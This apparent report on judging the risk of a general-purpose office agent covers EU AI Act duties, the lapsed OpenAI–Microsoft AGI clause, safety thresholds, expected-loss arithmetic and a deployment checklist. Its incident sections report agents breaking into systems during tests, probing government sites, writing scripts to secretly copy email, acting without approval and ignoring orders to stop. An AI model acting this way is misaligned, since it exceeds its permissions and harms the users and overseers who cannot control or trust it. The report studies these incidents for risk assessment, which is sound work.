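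The AI Office considered using benchmarks but called them "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. GPT-5.5's scores of 57% and 6% on two broad tests of agents give that view some support. Under a law that set a pass mark of 50% without naming the test, the model would have counted as general on one test but not on the other.

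Compute therefore seems to be an acceptable filter but a poor measure. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) recommends using it as a filter and then assessing each model individually. A profile of abilities like the ones Zhou and colleagues produce would inform that assessment far better than the FLOP count, because it would show whether a model can do anything besides transcribe speech. The Commission would need such a profile only for the few models whose status was in doubt.

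### The office agent under the Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in its FAQ that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

The company that trained the office agent's model must document it, give vendors the information they need to use it safely, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model presents a systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a vendor that only adds the harness is unlikely to have these duties. The vendor is still responsible for the system. A company that makes both the model and the harness has both sets of duties.

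A vendor that trains the model further could also become responsible for the modified model. In principle, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but the Commission again uses compute as the indicator and sets the threshold at a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the vendor would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP. Training the agent on simulations of 300 kinds of office work might greatly expand the range of tasks it can do while using much less compute than that.

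Generality matters much less for the system. The duties depend mostly on whether the system is high-risk, which it can be if it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment or law enforcement. The use that counts is the "intended purpose", which the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

This works well for a program sold to screen job applicants, but it is much harder to apply to an agent sold to help with any office task. Suppose a manager asks the agent for a rota based on when people are free. That is probably not a high-risk use. The next day she asks for one that gives the best shifts to the most punctual staff. That probably is a high-risk use, because the Act's list includes allocating work according to people's individual behaviour. Both are scheduling jobs that require much the same skill, and nobody has altered the agent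 between them.

Responsibility for an agent used to manage staff depends partly on what its vendor wrote. If the vendor advertised the agent for this use, it has to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, which include managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight. If the vendor's instructions ruled this use out, responsibility can move to the firm using the agent, because Article 25 makes a company the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. A manager could change the purpose in this way by typing one sentence, and the firm would then take on the provider's duties.

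The definition of intended purpose includes sales material, so a vendor that promises help with "any office task" and rules nothing out is in a weaker position than it may realise. One can argue that "any" includes the high-risk tasks. The vendor could answer that it never had those tasks in mind, and the definition doesn't clearly settle the matter.

The agent may also choose the sensitive use itself. If a manager asks it to find out why the shop keeps opening late, it might rank the staff by punctuality as one step. Neither the vendor nor the manager intended that, so a test based on the provider's stated intentions works poorly here. The firm can reduce the problem by getting a list of excluded uses from the vendor and keeping the agent out of personnel files.

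The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found no framework specific to agents in the EU or the United States, and only one elsewhere, which Singapore released in January 2026. Singapore's framework describes agents as usually having some ability to plan and act independently over several steps. An agent that does only one job could fit that description, because it covers autonomy rather than flexibility across domains.

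The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for breaking those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
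| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

joiningdots takes the delay as a sign that regulators find models easier to deal with than the systems built around them. Late standards are a more ordinary explanation, but it probably helped that the rules for models could start from a single number. Nobody has found an equivalent number for the purposes of an office agent.

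### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the history of a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but this definition was too vague to determine when those rights should end.

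The two companies reportedly agreed on a different test in 2023. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is easier to estimate than generality, but it doesn't measure the range of work a system can do. A system that only designs profitable drugs could meet a profit threshold, while one that can do every job a person can do might miss it if competitors sold something similar and pushed prices down.

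In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue lasted until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would now run to 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

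The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. It would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply. In February 2026, the companies said the definition in their contract had not changed, but did not state it.

By the end of April, the contract no longer depended on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this at the Astra briefing in September, telling journalists that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a report quoted in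 *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

At the same briefing, Brockman welcomed everyone to "the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* counts 129 days between the new contract and that remark and argues that the two should be read together. Under the October 2025 terms, outside experts would have had to check a formal declaration, with Microsoft's money at stake, whereas in September Brockman could express a personal opinion without any such review. The timing doesn't show that he was insincere.

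No public authority had to check it either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that the US government's review of models before release is voluntary, and that the European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the EU market. Those powers don't depend on whether anyone calls the model AGI.

The term AGI still appears in OpenAI's charter, in which the company commits to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have to judge its rival's chances itself, using a definition of AGI that its own president treats as a matter of opinion.

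### Safety thresholds for particular abilities

In the same week, OpenAI gave Astra another label that did have consequences. Astra became the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Fried explains that a model at this level has the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already slowed the release for more safety testing, and it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

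Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on particular dangers. The 2025 versions of these two frameworks and OpenAI's all covered the automation of AI research and help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also set thresholds for cyberattacks. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who can use the model.

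Breadth is neither necessary nor sufficient to cross most of these thresholds. A program that could only break into computers would be as narrow as AlphaGo, but it might still reach the critical level for cybersecurity. A model could draft contracts, plan trips and keep accounts as well as a median professional without crossing any of the thresholds.

The thresholds for AI research come closest to measuring generality. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. That job includes reading, programming, planning experiments and learning new methods, so a system that could do all of it would need some breadth and probably some ability to adapt. But it is one occupation, and AI companies have more reason to train their models for it than for bookkeeping or nursing.

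An agent's weakest abilities can disqualify it as AGI, as they do under the ten-ability definition, but a safety threshold depends on its strongest ability in a single dangerous field. An agent that could break into a bank's computer systems but could not remember corrections from one day to the next would therefore not be AGI, yet it would still need the strictest safeguards.

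## Using the results to assess the risk of a deployment

The risk of deploying the office agent depends on its test results, what the firm lets it do, and how much harm its mistakes would do. A 55% success rate at scheduling is a nuisance if a manager reads every rota before it goes out, but a much bigger problem if the agent can cancel people's shifts on its own.

Flexibility can add to the risk in several ways, and the evidence is better for some of them than for others.

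### Tasks that nobody tested

A general-purpose agent can take on tasks that nobody has tested it on. An office agent, for example, will draft a redundancy letter if asked, and it may get the notice period wrong. A program that only matches invoices doesn't pose this risk because it can't draft the letter.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that general agents may behave unexpectedly in contexts nobody anticipated, but they don't measure how often this happens. Other research is scarce. Raji and Bashir looked for peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents and ended up with 21, nearly all conceptual or legal.

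*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) draws repeatedly from about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents to estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. That chance started at about 15% and was still not far below 10% after 3,000 sessions. The result depends on how finely the failures are sorted. The study sorted at most 1,033 failed sessions into 538 kinds, so many failures counted as new because few others resembled them. Even so, new kinds of failure were still appearing after thousands of sessions in one domain, and an agent that works in twelve domains presumably has more ways to fail.

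A broader agent can also be misused in more ways, at least in principle. Someone who steals a login to the invoice program can do little except match invoices, while a stolen login to the office agent gives them help with research, writing and programming. Direct evidence that misuse grows with breadth is lacking, though.

### Good results that don't carry over

An uneven agent's results in one domain are poor evidence of how it will perform in another. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents dealing with emotional customers. At least one model succeeded in each of three trials on 68 of the 70 retail tasks, but on only 34 of the 50 tasks about films. These figures pool the successes of all 18 models, so a firm that uses one of them should expect fewer successes in both domains.

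Switching to a stronger model doesn't necessarily help. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings. On ten tasks outside the benchmark's main subject, all three agents tested averaged below 25 points out of 100. One result had a mean of 33.3 and a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what three runs scoring 100, 0 and 0 would give. In one harness, GPT-5 did not consistently beat the smaller o4-mini on half of these tasks. Scores were also low in the main subject, so this is better evidence that the agents are unreliable than that their abilities are uneven across domains. It is still a good reason to repeat the tests after an upgrade.

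### Agents that went outside their task

An agent that can work out how to use an unfamiliar program may also complete a task in ways its deployer did not foresee and would not have allowed. There were several such cases in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during similar tests.

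Agents have also caused trouble while working on ordinary research questions, not only when told to practise hacking. Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites* describes agents that were looking for information on US government websites. When the usual methods failed, some tried unauthorised routes. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised the Securities and Exchange Commission's systems, and an attempt on an Education Department site failed.

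These cases are good evidence that agents find routes their developers didn't foresee, but weaker evidence that new learning was responsible, since a model may have picked up the necessary skills in training. Not every case starts with an obstacle. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but isn't sure.

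Nobody knows how common this behaviour is. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that by May 2026, METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. The number of tasks these came from is unknown, so the count doesn't give a rate. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic had an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts, and it missed an incident that the company found later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI told ITPro that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

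The best-documented cases come from developers' training and testing, so they don't give the firm a failure rate for a product, but they do suggest what to look for. ITPro reports that both companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that left agents connected to the internet, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. An office agent could easily face both, for example if a manager asks for a document that no longer exists and the agent has more access than anyone realises.

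### One model in many places

If a hundred firms use the same agent, one fault can hurt all of them on the same day. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance each month of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected total loss is $1 million a month whether or not the failures are related. The chance that all hundred firms fail in the same month is practically zero if the failures are independent, but if they all come from one fault in the model, there is a 1% chance each month of a combined loss of $100 million.

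Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the mistakes that models made on 50 forecasting questions. Errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and at 0.40 between different models. If N forecasters' errors all correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

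N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models about 2.2.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys its backup agent from another vendor may therefore get less protection than it expects. Counting providers can also overstate how diverse a group of models is, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

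Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of this exclusion is reasonable, because applicants with no relevant experience should rank low everywhere. But applicants whom the models all wrongly rank low also get no interviews.

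These studies used exam questions, forecasts and CVs, and evidence is lacking on how often deployed agents fail together. Until there is some, the firm shouldn't treat a second copy of the model as an independent check on the first. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

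### A profile of the office agent in three deployments

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without direction, efficacy is how much it can change its environment, and goal complexity is how complicated an aim it can pursue. The fourth property is generality, which is rated on the G scale.

Efficacy depends on how much the agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters. An agent with moderate influence is at E.2 in a simulation, at E.3 if it acts through people, and at E.4 if it acts directly on the physical world.

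The firm could let its agent do research without changing anything, draft emails and payments for a person to approve, or send emails and make payments on its own. The profiles might look like this.

| Deployment | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research | A.3 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Drafting with approval | A.3 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Sending and paying unaided | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.3 |

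The model and the range of subjects it can handle are the same in all three deployments, so the generality rating should be the same too, whether it is G.4 or another. Goal complexity rises in the last deployment because the agent must pay suppliers on time, avoid emptying the account and watch for fraud, all at once. The scale doesn't clearly cover bank transfers, which move no physical object. The table rates them like physical actions because the agent can complete them without a person's involvement and the firm may be unable to undo them.

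Read-only research can still do harm when people act on it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes an engineer who asked an in-house agent about a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer without his approval, and another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive data they had no permission to see. Meta said that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. The agent's actual permissions must also be read-only. If the office agent still has an unrestricted shell and internet connection, it can make changes even when instructed not to.

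Human approval is a safeguard only while people keep reviewing the agent's actions. Mint reports that a technology reviewer let Meta's Muse agent help him sell a keyboard, and the agent accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer the reviewer's address for collection. By choosing "Always" when the agent asked for permission, he had moved it from drafting with approval to something much closer to acting on its own, but he thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer.

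When the agent sends and pays on its own, a person may find out about a mistake only afterwards. A test that checks only the final result may also miss some of these mistakes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades each run by its result, then searches the databases and logs for hidden failures. One such failure is a repeated action that takes effect twice. In the office, the agent could pay an invoice twice, which is the problem the manager first asked it to find. The firm can't rely on telling the agent to stop, either. Futurism also mentions an agent that nearly wiped out a Meta safety director's inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop.

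The profile is useful for comparing deployments, but it doesn't include how often the agent fails. Two agents with identical profiles could have failure rates of 1% and 20%.

### What the untested tasks cost

To estimate its losses, the firm can divide the agent's work into groups. For each group, it multiplies the number of tasks, n, by the failure rate, p, and the average cost of a failure, c, and then adds up the results:

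expected loss = Σ n × p × c

In this invented example, the agent does 10,000 tasks a month.

| Tasks | Number | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In tested domains | 9,500 | 1% | $50 | $4,750 |
| Outside them | 500 | 20% | $2,000 | $200,000 |

The untested tasks are 5% of the work but account for 98% of the expected loss. The average failure rate across all 10,000 tasks is just under 2%, which sounds good but doesn't show that the expected loss is concentrated in the untested tasks.

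The firm could reduce the loss in several ways. It could remove the agent's access to the systems that most of the untested tasks require, so that 90% of those tasks go back to the staff. It could lower the spending limit, which wouldn't prevent failures but might reduce the average cost of a failure on an untested task to $500. It could also test the agent on the unfamiliar work. Suppose the 500 tasks are split equally among five domains, and the agent fails 5% of the time in four of them and 80% of the time in the fifth. The average is still 20%, but the firm now knows which domain to withdraw the agent from.

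| Change | Expected monthly loss from the agent |
|---|---|
| None | $204,750 |
| Halve the failure rate in tested domains | $202,375 |
| Limit untested failures to an average of $500 | $54,750 |
| Test the five domains and withdraw the worst | $44,750 |
| Send 90% of untested tasks back to staff | $24,750 |

Making the agent better at what it already does well saves almost nothing. Sending the untested tasks back to staff saves the most before counting staff time. At $60 each, those 450 tasks cost $27,000 in staff time, which brings the total to $51,750. Testing the domains and withdrawing the agent from only the worst one sends back 100 tasks and costs $6,000 in staff time, for a total of $50,750. The two options cost about the same in the first month, before the cost of testing. Testing doesn't have to be expensive, since 30 trial jobs in each domain would easily distinguish an 80% failure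 rate from a 5% one.

The result depends heavily on the 20%, which is a guess because nobody has tested those tasks. At 5% the untested tasks would cost $50,000 a month, and at 40%, $400,000. The number of untested tasks may also grow, because the staff will probably ask for more as they discover how much the agent can do. If untested work grows from 5% to 10% of the total, the expected loss almost doubles, to $404,500, even though the agent is no worse than before.

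### Rare and severe harm

Many small losses and one rare, ruinous loss can have the same average cost. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a month, and one task in 10 million leads it to destroy the firm's records, at a cost of $50 million. That adds $50,000 to the expected monthly loss, the same as 25 ordinary failures at $2,000 each. The firm can afford the ordinary failures, but losing its records would put it out of business, and there is about a 1.2% chance of that in any year.

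Testing can't rule out very rare failures. If an agent completes n independent tests without a certain failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure's true rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand tests, that limit is 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million would take 30 million tests without the failure, or 250 years of the agent's work.

The Good-Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next job will reveal a kind of failure not seen before. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of jobs tested. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 400 jobs, the chance is about 12/400, or 3%. The reasoning is that if many kinds have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up yet.

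Li and colleagues developed a stricter method that gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, instead of an estimate. The limit stays valid however often the testers look at the results, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. With an ordinary confidence limit, looking repeatedly makes them more likely to stop on a lucky result. For the coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%. A variant that labelled most sessions automatically needed only 896 careful checks, but 8,943 sessions in total. The method requires the testers to know how their mix of tasks differs from real use, which is difficult if the staff keep finding new uses for the agent.

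Li and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. If an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can set an upper bound on the expected harm. The firm therefore has to limit the harm directly, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach. The agent then can't destroy the only copy of the records, however likely it is to try.

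### What published benchmarks leave out

A firm that can't afford its own tests will rarely find these numbers in published benchmarks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks to find out whether a government office could rely on the benchmarks. Its criteria are that a benchmark should test whole processes in which one step depends on another, use realistic public-sector tasks, and report both cost and fairness.

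No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported what the agent cost to run, and 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, such as whether the agent worked equally well in different languages. One paper reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested whole processes specific to the public sector, in areas such as courts, logistics and security.

A language model did most of the classification, and it agreed poorly with the researchers on whether a benchmark tested a whole process. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the model was generally more generous than they were, so it is unlikely to have overlooked a complete benchmark. It was more generous about whole processes and realism, but in the sample they checked, it classified only 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with the researchers' 23.5%, so it may have missed a few. The main finding probably still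 holds because so few papers report fairness at all.

Most of these gaps matter to private firms as well. An agent could have an excellent average score and still handle complaints written in Polish less well than those written in English. The "cost" in the study also covers only running the agent, while the loss calculation needs the cost of the agent's mistakes. That depends on the deployment, so a general benchmark could hardly supply it.

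### Whether it matters that the agent is close to AGI

The loss calculation does not depend on whether the agent is AGI. Even with proof that the agent met the definition of Competent AGI, the firm would need the same failure rates, costs and permissions to calculate the loss.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that followed the release of OpenAI's o3 model, goes further and argues that declaring AGI has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety, because no level of capability brings sudden effects. It distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, which depends on how people design those surroundings. The office agent, for example, has the same capability in all three deployments but very different power in each.

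*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents advanced AI as a greater danger but also rejects the AGI label as a basis for policy. Much like the companies' safety frameworks, it focuses instead on specific capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that talk of AGI can create an illusion of consensus. If the firm's assessment stated that the agent was "not AGI", readers could interpret that differently, and some would take it to mean "safe".

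The opposing view is that some harms can't be attributed to any one deployment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues that creating AGI without knowing how to control it could be catastrophic. Automated AI research is the clearest example of how this might happen. The office agent's developer might use the same model to design its successor, and that successor to design the next, until the models improve faster than anyone can test them. Even if every customer calculated its own expected losses correctly, none of the calculations would include this risk.

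*AGI is not a milestone* doubts that AI research could speed up without limit, because progress also depends on computing power and real-world data. But it concedes that this could be wrong, and it supports early warning systems for AI that improves itself. It adds that definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. This seems right, so anyone worried about automated AI research should test whether a model can do AI research.

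The essay's distinction between capability and power looks weaker after the events of 2026. Agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, so their power depended partly on their capability. Restrictions that hold a weak agent may not hold a strong one, so the designer has to know how capable the agent is. This is true even if people made mistakes in designing the tests, as the companies' own explanations suggest.

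The best argument for considering how close an agent is to AGI is that a list of dangerous abilities includes only the dangers somebody has thought of. An agent that could learn almost any job might also learn to do harm in ways nobody has listed. Developers and governments therefore have reason to watch for broad improvements in agents' ability to adapt, as well as to test for particular dangers. The firm deploying the agent has little influence over any of this, and can leave the AGI label out of its own assessment without losing anything.

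### A checklist for the firm

1. Write down the model version, harness, tools, permissions, users and supervisor. If any of these differ between two uses of the agent, assess them separately.
2. Rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality for each use.
3. Collect a month of real requests and mark the ones that fall outside the tested domains.
4. Record the failure rate in each domain, and use the rate over repeated attempts where the agent has to be right every time. Check the logs as well as the final results.
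5. Estimate what a failure would cost, including the cost to customers, suppliers and staff.
6. Calculate the expected loss for each group of tasks, with a low and a high guess for the untested ones. Spend the testing budget where the difference between the two is largest.
7. List the harms that the firm could not survive or undo. Remove the permissions that make them possible, however unlikely they seem.
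8. In a sealed copy of the firm's systems, give the agent some tasks that it can't complete with the access it has. Reject it for unaided use if it looks for a way around the restriction instead of reporting the problem.
9. Find out which checks and backups depend on the same model, and keep at least one that doesn't.
10. Check the legal duties for each use and any safety threshold that the developer says the model has reached.
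11. Start with read-only research or drafting with approval, and add one permission at a time.
12. Repeat the assessment when the model, harness or permissions change, or when the share of untested requests rises.
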